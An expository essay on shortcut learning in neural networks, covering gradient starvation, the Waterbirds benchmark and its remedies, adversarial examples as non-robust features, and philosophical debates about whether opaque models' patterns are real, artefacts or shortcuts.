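Gradient starvation describes how one feature can prevent another from being learned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea and proved that it occurs in a simplified model of wide networks. An example changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong or is unsure about it. Once a strong feature has settled most examples, little gradient is left for anything else. Formally, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

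$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$. Making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with two classes of points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network used both directions and learned a curved boundary. After a small shift left a narrow gap between the classes, it used only the horizontal direction. They also discuss a thought experiment in which a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can get every answer right by following the arrows, and training then does nothing to make it learn chess. They see the fault as the failure to learn chess and consider learning the arrows harmless in itself.

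In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract the feature, which they call availability. They generated data with two features and varied these properties independently. For each network, they calculated how much it relied on the shortcut compared with the statistically best classifier for the same data. In one test, the intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and the difference was larger for deeper networks.

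In photographs, the background is usually more available than the object because it covers more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, an image network favoured its colour even where the square's colour was more reliable. Snow behind a wolf has the same size advantage.

Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. In the two-number example, by contrast, a linear model followed brightness purely because of its scale. The results differ because the features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, which allows a linear model to correct for scale during training, whereas the features in the tank pictures never disagree.

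Most of this evidence comes from data that the researchers built. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in such images. They supply a definition and establish the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The preference for easy features also has benefits, since Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation keeps the network from fitting accidental details if the strongest feature remains reliable in new conditions.

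### The Waterbirds benchmark

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created a larger test resembling the wolf experiment. They cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and placed each bird on a new background of water or land. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

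Bird and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network, which classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. On new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. That group, waterbirds on land, makes up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. A pure background detector would score about 95% on average and 0% on its worst group, so the network did not rely on the background alone.

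Hermann and colleagues used pictures from Waterbirds to test whether the availability of the background was responsible. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to repair the fault with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of the group that is currently doing worst:

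$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$. At first this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9%. On a second benchmark, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare, it made no difference at all, leaving the figure at 41.1%. The networks already classified almost every training picture correctly, so the worst group had hardly any training loss left to reduce.

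Group DRO became effective when Sagawa and colleagues also penalised large weights heavily, which prevented the network from fitting every picture. Under that penalty, accuracy on the rare group was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, as one would expect when a classifier stops relying on a cue that usually works.

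A simpler remedy, drawing examples from each group equally often, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. Much of the problem there therefore came from the proportions of the data. On a task about contradictions between sentences, the same remedy lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, whereas group DRO raised it to 77.7%. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for a network than another's.

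### Retraining only the last layer

These results do not show whether a network that follows the background has learned anything about birds. In a typical image network, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer, a linear classifier like the one in the worked example, weights and adds them. The network could therefore follow the background because the earlier layers never learned to represent the bird, or because they did and the last layer gave it too little weight.

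In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these possibilities by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and testing each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the birds against a plain grey background. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Training pictures | Birds on land or water | Birds on plain grey |
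|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water still recognised almost all the birds when the background was removed. It could classify the birds without the background, but the background had more influence on its classification when the two conflicted.

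Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer of an ordinarily trained network with a new one fitted to a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The worst-group gain is smaller than it would be against the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary training, but it is still large for a procedure that changes only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that the features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

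The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many birds, so they may have learned bird features there and merely kept them. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, which join a digit to a second image. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to the output of their earlier layers, could identify the second image with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When it showed a car or truck, accuracy was good only if the digit sometimes disagreed with the label. As Shah and colleagues had argued, a shortcut that is simple enough and perfectly reliable can keep a network from learning a complex feature well, but a few exceptions in the data may be enough to prevent this.

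Last-layer retraining also works less well against some shortcuts than others. Image networks of that period tended to classify by texture when texture and shape conflicted. A network trained on ImageNet followed shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on the altered pictures reached 81.4%.

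### Whether someone must name the shortcut first

All these repairs depended on knowing that the background was the problem. Sagawa and colleagues needed a group label for every training picture, and Kirichenko and colleagues needed a smaller balanced set. The developers in the tank story had not thought of the weather. If they had, they could have photographed some tanks in sunshine and not needed a special method.

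Researchers have tried to do without this knowledge. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats the examples that network gets wrong as the exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, but the method uses group labels to choose its settings. They add that virtually every method in this literature does so, including those that train without such labels. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is a later attempt to find a remedy without group annotation.

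Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. The network gains less from growing more confident in its strongest feature, and the other features continue to receive gradient. On the blond-hair task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% without group labels in training, compared with 87.8% for group DRO. It required four settings, tuned separately for the two classes. On the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues devised, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Pezeshki and colleagues caution that the settings for all the methods in that comparison were chosen using the test data with the reversed colours, which developers would not normally have.

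Spectral decoupling could not have fixed the two-number tank classifier, because shape and brightness never vary separately in its training set. If the weights start at zero, any loss that depends only on the score and the label will keep moving them in the ratio 1:3.

Training data from one source cannot reveal which cues will still predict the label during deployment. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that one must compare features with each other. A method that does not require the shortcut to be specified must rely on an assumption, such as that the shortcut is whatever the network learns first or most strongly. Simplicity bias and availability explain why this assumption is often good, but it will do harm where the easiest feature to learn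 is also the right one.

Defenders of the defect view can reply to this objection that developers can vary the conditions in which they collect examples without knowing which condition matters. Dietterich's team, whose insect classifier relied on bubbles in the alcohol, could have avoided the problem without thinking of bubbles. If the student workers had photographed the specimens in random order instead of one class at a time, the bubbles would not have indicated the class. However, this method protects only against conditions that somebody varies, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even large and varied collections usually contain many shortcuts.

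Calling the mismatch a defect also requires deciding which rule the classifier should have learned. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also acknowledge that in medicine developers may want a classifier to improve on human judgement, in which case the features people already use are an incomplete guide to what it should learn.

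## The view that the machine has found real patterns people do not perceive

When Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the tank story in 1992, they questioned whether a network that learns an unintended rule has made a mistake. In the passage, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces, they compare the network's task to intelligence-test questions that ask how a sequence continues. The sequence 2, 4, 6 can continue with 8, or with 10 if each number is the sum of the two before it. Most people answer 8, but nothing in the sequence makes 10 wrong. When a network makes an unexpected association, the Dreyfuses write, one could equally well say that it "has all along been acting on a different definition" of the category.

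They concluded that a network will share people's sense of how to generalise only if it shares the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialisation. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year requires only that the network share people's common-sense understanding of the world. The tank story would be weak support for either version even if someone could show that it happened, because it concerns one network and one wood. The repairs to the Waterbirds networks count against the first, stronger version, because retraining the last layer did not make a network any more like a brain, although the repairs did depend on people's judgement about what mattered.

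The network in the Dreyfuses' story learned a consistent category of its own, woods with shadows, but that category was useless for finding tanks. A bolder claim is that networks sometimes use patterns that people cannot perceive and that do predict what people want to know. The main evidence comes from research on fooling image classifiers.

### Features that an invisible change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People cannot see the difference, but a neural network labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs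 and training data, which tend to give the same wrong label.

Most researchers had treated adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier err, as aberrations caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations work because they change features that really do predict the label. People naturally recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but ordinary training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label.

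Their definitions make this precise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any function that assigns a number to a picture $x$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

so a useful feature is one that correlates with the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes too small for people to notice:

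$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. For example, a feature whose value is always $+1$ or $-1$ might agree with the label in 80% of pictures. Its average in the first formula is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If an invisible change can flip the feature's value in any picture, the worst-case changes make it disagree with the label in every picture, and the average in the second formula is $-1$.

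Snow is a robust feature by this definition, because an imperceptible change does not remove snow from a photograph. But snow stops predicting wolves in other places. A non-robust feature could in principle be invisible to people and still predict reliably wherever the classifier is used.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are predictive by themselves. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a target class, changed the picture imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class, and labeled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a second network on only these changed pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

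With randomly chosen targets, the second network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures and about 10% for guessing. On nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, the corresponding scores were 87.9% and 96.6%. The visible content of these pictures was almost unrelated to their labels, although the researcher Gabriel Goh found that it contained a small amount of information about them.

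A stricter version of the experiment removes that doubt. Ilyas and colleagues gave every class a fixed wrong target, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would call an ordinary dog a cat and get nearly everything wrong. The second network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet groups, so it must have learned a good deal from changes that people cannot see.

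Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robustified" dataset, from which they tried to remove the non-robust features. They first produced a robust network by adversarial training, which uses the most damaging permitted version of each picture. For each original picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted it until the robust network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same values for both. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. The features that the robust network used therefore still matched the label, while everything else came from the random picture and was unrelated to the label. For comparison, they built a control set in the same way using an ordinary network. The table gives accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, first unaltered and then with adversarial changes of two sizes.

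| Training | Unaltered | Smaller changes | Changes twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified set still classified almost half of the pictures with the smaller changes correctly, so the weakness comes at least partly from the data. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.3% to 90.8%, as expected if it stops a network from using predictive features. The lower score for the robustified set is harder to interpret because the control set also lost accuracy, so the way the sets were constructed must itself lower accuracy somewhat.

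Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes to a picture should make no difference. They also conclude that as long as a model relies on features people do not perceive, an explanation of its answers in terms that people understand will leave out part of what the model uses.

The results of these experiments rule out the idea that networks only react to memorised noise. But because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, the results do not show that non-robust features would still predict the labels under other conditions. Brightness in the invented tank photographs would also predict the labels of test photographs from the same collection.

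### Distillation, and two later tests

The online journal *Distill* devoted a special issue to the claim, and Buckner reports that even the sceptical commentators largely replicated the experiments. One of them, Eric Wallace, objected that the results were a special case of distillation, in which one model passes on what it has learned to another. The wrong-looking labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the second network could pick up what the first had learned. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that the first network could have passed on only the non-robust features.

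The reply answers part of the objection. The visible content of the pictures did not match their new labels, so whatever helped the second network must have come from the invisible changes. But the first network had assigned the altered pictures to those labels, so its own rule already fitted them. A second network that learned a similar rule would also do well on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the patterns belong to the things in the photographs or to the way such networks process photographs.

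Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of learning. Using Ilyas and colleagues' method, they built robust and non-robust versions of two image collections. They trained networks on each version in the usual way, with labels, and by three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. To measure what the networks had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to the networks' output and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached when the networks were trained on natural pictures.

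On CIFAR-10, the robust pictures gave at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every method, but the non-robust pictures gave as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the non-robust pictures gave 64.5% of the natural accuracy when the network learned from labels and 14.1% when it learned by removing noise. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

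This is good evidence that the patterns are less general than ears and tails, but it does not show that they are unreal. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks that had learned from labels, which gave learning from labels an advantage in the comparison. Training a network to fill in missing patches also does little to make it learn a faint pattern, even one that predicts the class well. The robust features also did poorly in the test, since they hardly protected the networks trained by the other methods against attack.

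The other test was whether every adversarial example uses a predictive feature. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then made adversarial examples that fooled the attacked network but not four others that differed only in their random starting weights. Training on these examples gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs because they exploit weaknesses in one network.

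When the experimenters flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures, about 86% of the bugs went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one. Both kinds occur in practice, and their proportions depend on how much the attack can change the picture. When each colour value could move by only one step on a 255-step scale, 64% of the successful attacks left the other networks' answers almost unchanged. When it could move by eight steps, only 0.2% did.

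Crawford and colleagues therefore confirm the central finding of 2019 but narrow it, since some adversarial examples contain predictive patterns and others do not. Their comparison networks all had the same design, however, so a pattern created by such networks would cause errors in all of them and look like a feature of the data. Another of their results supports this concern. A network trained on a robustified dataset went back to using non-robust features, and it scored 2.0% against changes of eight steps, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They infer that features depend on how a network processes the pictures as well as on the dataset.

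### Green, grue and natural kinds

Even if some of these patterns predict reliably, that does not mean scientists should study them, since any body of data contains endless regularities and scientists investigate very few. Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction."

Goodman asked why a green emerald supports the claim that all emeralds are green. He defined a rival property, "grue", which in Buckner's wording means "green before time *t* or blue after time *t*". If *t* is the start of the year 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims differ about emeralds in 2101. The riddle is to explain why nobody takes the second claim seriously.

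Goodman rejected the obvious answer that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue before $t$ and green afterwards, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards", and the definition of green would then mention a date. Goodman called properties like green projectible, meaning that one can extend them from known cases to new ones. His only explanation for why they are projectible was that people have long used the words for them successfully. He called this entrenchment, and for all anyone knows it could be a historical accident.

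The shape and brightness rules for the invented tank photographs pose the same problem. Both rules fit the photographs but give different answers for a tank in sunlight, just as the two rules for emeralds give different answers for the emeralds of 2101.

W. V. Quine answered that the preference for green is not an accident. Some similarities seem natural to people because evolution shaped human perception to notice those that helped their ancestors survive. This gives some reason to trust properties that seem natural, at least as a starting point. Non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, because people do not notice when they change. Some research makes this distinction less clear. Zhou and Firestone found that people could guess the label a network would give to an adversarial picture much more often than chance. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart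 Hans Problem*, objects that the pictures in such studies represent a selected subset of the ways to fool a network.

Quine's answer allows unnatural features in science. Buckner points out that Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up the everyday sense of similarity and keep whatever features served their best theories. Buckner suggests that networks might offer a different starting point from the one evolution provided. He compares people to animals with four types of colour receptor, which can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most humans cannot. The contrasts are real, and they might explain why a mating display works.

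His main example is protein folding, which he admits is speculative. On its first entry in a prediction contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, possibly by using complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. People's ancestors never had to judge which properties of a protein matter, so Quine's reason for trusting natural-seeming features is weak there. His reason does not help in the wolf case either, because snow is a natural-seeming feature that people see at once, but it is a poor guide to identifying wolves.

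### Patterns made by the instrument

The argument over non-robust features had mostly been about whether they are real patterns or noise. Buckner argues that some could be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. An artefact can contain information about its source and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

His simplest example is the Doppler effect. If a train with a 400-hertz horn approaches at 30 metres per second, a listener beside the track hears about 439 hertz, and about 368 hertz once the train has passed. A naive listener would think the horn had changed its note. Someone who knows the cause can work out the train's speed from the two notes, and weather forecasters use the same effect.

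The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does, because it comes from building a complicated function out of simple parts. Take a signal that repeatedly jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ and back, and approximate it by adding up smooth waves:

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

The true signal is exactly 1 just after the jump at $x = 0$, but with five waves the sum rises to about 1.18 before it settles. Adding more waves does not remove the overshoot. With 125 waves the peak is still about 1.18, though it is 0.013 units from the jump instead of 0.31. An analyst could use the overshoot to locate the jump very precisely, but would get the wrong height for the signal there. Buckner imagines an overshoot in a heartbeat recording, which might help in finding the rhythm but could lead to a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

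In both cases the artefact became useful, or at least harmless, once people understood its origin. The same happened with a chequered texture in computer-generated pictures, after researchers traced it to one step of the generating network and found ways to reduce it. No theory explains the origin of non-robust features, so Buckner thinks it would be wasteful to discard them and dangerous to rely on them naively.

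Buckner proposes that researchers sort the features into types and find out which network designs produce each type. Goh had already described two. One combines many weak, fragile signals into a single strong one, and Buckner thinks scientists might want to keep these. The other mixes a sound feature with a useless fragile one, much as "grue" mixes green and blue, and the sound feature alone could always replace it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments already rule out this second type, because a network could not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from it.

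### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Hans was a horse that appeared to count and do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators found that he was watching his trainer for subtle cues. Machine-learning researchers use the name Clever Hans for models that rely on shortcuts, as the snow detector did.

Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network trained on a vast and poorly understood body of data succeeds by using features that hold throughout the data and help with prediction, but for which nobody has a concept. Its users can then predict things they do not understand. Hans's trainer would have been in a similar position if the horse had really been doing sums by a method unknown to mathematicians.

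Boge attributes "functional concept proxies" to such a network, without claiming that it understands anything. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy for a given set of tasks if it plays the same causal role in them as a concept plays in a person's thinking, but stops doing so in some other task. In one study, researchers switched off certain units in a picture-generating network and the trees disappeared from its pictures. Those units played the causal role of a concept of trees, at least in that task. But the same researchers also found units that produced meaningless defects, typically vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. Boge thinks it more plausible that the network had learned correlations between groups of pixels than that it had concepts of beds and trees.

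His scientific examples show networks recovering quantities that physicists already use. In one, researchers trained a network to spot a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then removed the information that the particle's mass carried. In the simpler of two simulations, the network could then do no better than guess. In another, a network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's motion after compressing the data into three numbers. One varied with the damping of the swing, another with the spring constant, and the third hardly varied.

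These examples make it credible that a network can find a scientifically relevant quantity without anyone naming it first. They are not cases of the Actually Smart Hans problem, because the researchers already had the concepts. Boge acknowledges that the pendulum was easy to interpret only because they knew which quantities to plot the three numbers against. For a quantity as unfamiliar as quantum spin once was, they would not know what to plot. He argues that the problem could easily arise with current networks but does not claim that anyone has documented it. Cases in which scientists did follow up an unfamiliar feature need separate examination.

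### Telling the cases apart

On a held-out test, Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans look the same. Boge writes that dealing with Clever Hans requires insight into the features that the network could be relying on. Someone who suspects that a horse is reading its trainer can hide the trainer, but no one knows what to hide from a network that relies on something nobody has thought of. Boge clearly distinguishes the two possibilities but gives no procedure for deciding between them.

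Buckner borrows a test from sociology, which he calls triangulation. Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they study the same question with several methods and trust a result that recurs. For networks, this means training very different kinds on the same data and checking whether the same feature appears. Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, and non-robust features did badly in it. Buckner admits that triangulation is difficult because one must know which differences between methods matter. Crawford and colleagues varied only the random starting weights, which is too small a difference to expose an artefact of the network's design.

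Triangulation can also give the wrong answer about the wolves. If every wolf in a collection stands on snow, every method can find the snow, and their agreement shows only that the snow is in the pictures. Agreement between methods is evidence against an artefact, but a shortcut can easily pass this test. Defenders of the defect view can suggest a second test, using pictures from more varied conditions, which may expose the shortcut. An artefact might survive the second test as long as the same network processes all the pictures, so a feature that nobody can recognise would have to pass both tests to count as a real pattern.

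## Whether reliable answers are enough without a tie to scientific knowledge

A ranger who uses a network to count wolves may not care whether it relies on a real pattern, an artefact or a shortcut, as long as the answers are right. Some philosophers think proper testing justifies this attitude. Others hold that a model with no known tie to scientific knowledge can predict things but cannot help anyone understand them. These views are partly about different questions, since people can be justified in acting on an answer they do not understand. But the philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can show that a model is reliable without knowing what its answers depend on.

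### Reliability as a reason for trust

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the retina works. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied the idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to check step by step. Their computational reliabilism holds that a researcher may believe a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does can come from checking the program against its equations and against measurements, from varying its assumptions to see whether the results hold, from the track record of similar methods, and from expert judgement.

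The argument loses some of this support when it moves from simulations to neural networks. Scientists build simulations from theories, but they can train a network without putting in any theory, law or mechanism, as Boon (2020) points out in *How scientists are brought back into science*. An expert can judge a weather simulation partly by its equations for air pressure. If a network has no such equations, the reliabilist depends much more on test scores.

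In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) defends opaque models on different grounds. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. They can often pursue that goal directly. For example, a hospital worried about unequal treatment can compare a network's error rates across patient groups without looking inside it.

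Prediction can also be a legitimate scientific goal in itself. Ratti (2026) gives an example from cancer genomics in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Biologists cannot turn a large network into a description of the mechanism that produces a tumour. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular classes, they can check the network's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements.

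On these views, the snow classifier is faulty because it misclassifies wolves when there is no snow. Its use of a feature that zoologists don't use to identify wolves is not in itself a fault. If wolves always stood on snow and huskies never did, the same classifier would be reliable, and a reliabilist would not object to it.

The classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves would have passed a held-out test that paired the same animals with the same backgrounds. In a footnote to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) writes that nobody has yet shown how to justify trusting a network's outputs without appealing to its internal logic or to past success such as held-out accuracy. So the reliabilist needs a better test of success.

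### What a better test would have to do

A model is reliable only under particular conditions, so a test has to sample the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose that the ranger's cameras photograph wolves all year and that 10% of the wolves stand on bare ground. The snow classifier calls all of those huskies. The ranger picks 100 of the photographed wolves at random, having identified them from DNA in their hair. The probability that none of the 100 stands on bare ground is

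$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about one in 38,000. The test would almost certainly expose the fault even if nobody had thought of snow, and it requires no knowledge of the network's features.

This test gives the reliabilist a real but limited warrant. If only one wolf in a thousand stood on bare ground, the 100 photographs would have a 90% chance of including no such wolf, and the ranger would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The result also applies only to those cameras and seasons, so a colleague who moves the system to a warmer country would have to repeat the test there. Nobody can randomly sample conditions that do not yet exist.

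Testers can instead combine the conditions deliberately, by showing the classifier both wolves and huskies on both snow and grass. If the classifier gets 25 out of 25 right in every group, an error rate above about 11% in any one group becomes implausible. But each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of groups. Ten conditions make 1,024 groups, which require 25,600 photographs at 25 per group. Testers therefore have to choose a few conditions, and to choose well they need to know something about wolves, cameras and weather. A reliabilist can accept a model whose features match no theory, but still needs scientific knowledge to design this kind of test.

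### Opaque models as guides to discovery

Duede avoids much of this difficulty by arguing that a network's opacity matters when scientists treat its output as a finding, but need not matter when the output only suggests what to investigate. This follows a long-standing distinction in philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which researchers arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right.

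His clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, and they suspected a connection between the two kinds. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three inputs stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved that for every knot $K$ of the type called hyperbolic,

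$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature, vol and inj are two other geometric quantities, and $c$ is the same constant for all such knots. The proof does not depend on the network. If the network had relied on a coincidental pattern in the training examples, the mathematicians would have wasted time but would not have proved a false theorem.

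In the second case, researchers divided the ground into blocks and trained a network to forecast which ones would have aftershocks following an earthquake. They scored forecasts by the probability that a block with an aftershock receives a higher value than a block without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, all measures of stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs.

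Duede holds that the revised earthquake theory, like the theorem, rests on its own evidence rather than on the network. The theory is less separate from the network than the theorem is, because it is tested against data rather than proved. If researchers tested it only on the earthquakes used to train the network, a quirk in that data could both shape the theory and seem to confirm it. They would need data from other earthquakes for an independent check.

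Under Duede's argument, a zoologist can treat the snow classifier's success as a hint. The zoologist might ask whether wolves prefer snowy ground, check, and drop the idea if it proved wrong. But no one can use the classifier's answers to count wolves on the same basis, because those answers would then be findings and would need their own justification.

### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Sullivan (2022) takes the opposing view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which asks why some networks help people understand the world and others do not. Sullivan blames "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. The usual explanation is that networks are too complex to follow.

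She introduces the idea with a simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin when more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, although every coin would have tolerated being in a minority. This shows how mild preferences could divide a city, but whether they do divide real cities remained unknown until researchers collected evidence about where people want to live, many years later. Tracing the path of each coin or knowing which programming language someone had used to run the model would not have answered that question.

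Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help explain why a doctor should remove a particular mole.

The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and forecast 78 disorders 15% more accurately than before. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test gives little information about a patient. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and link uncertainty is higher.

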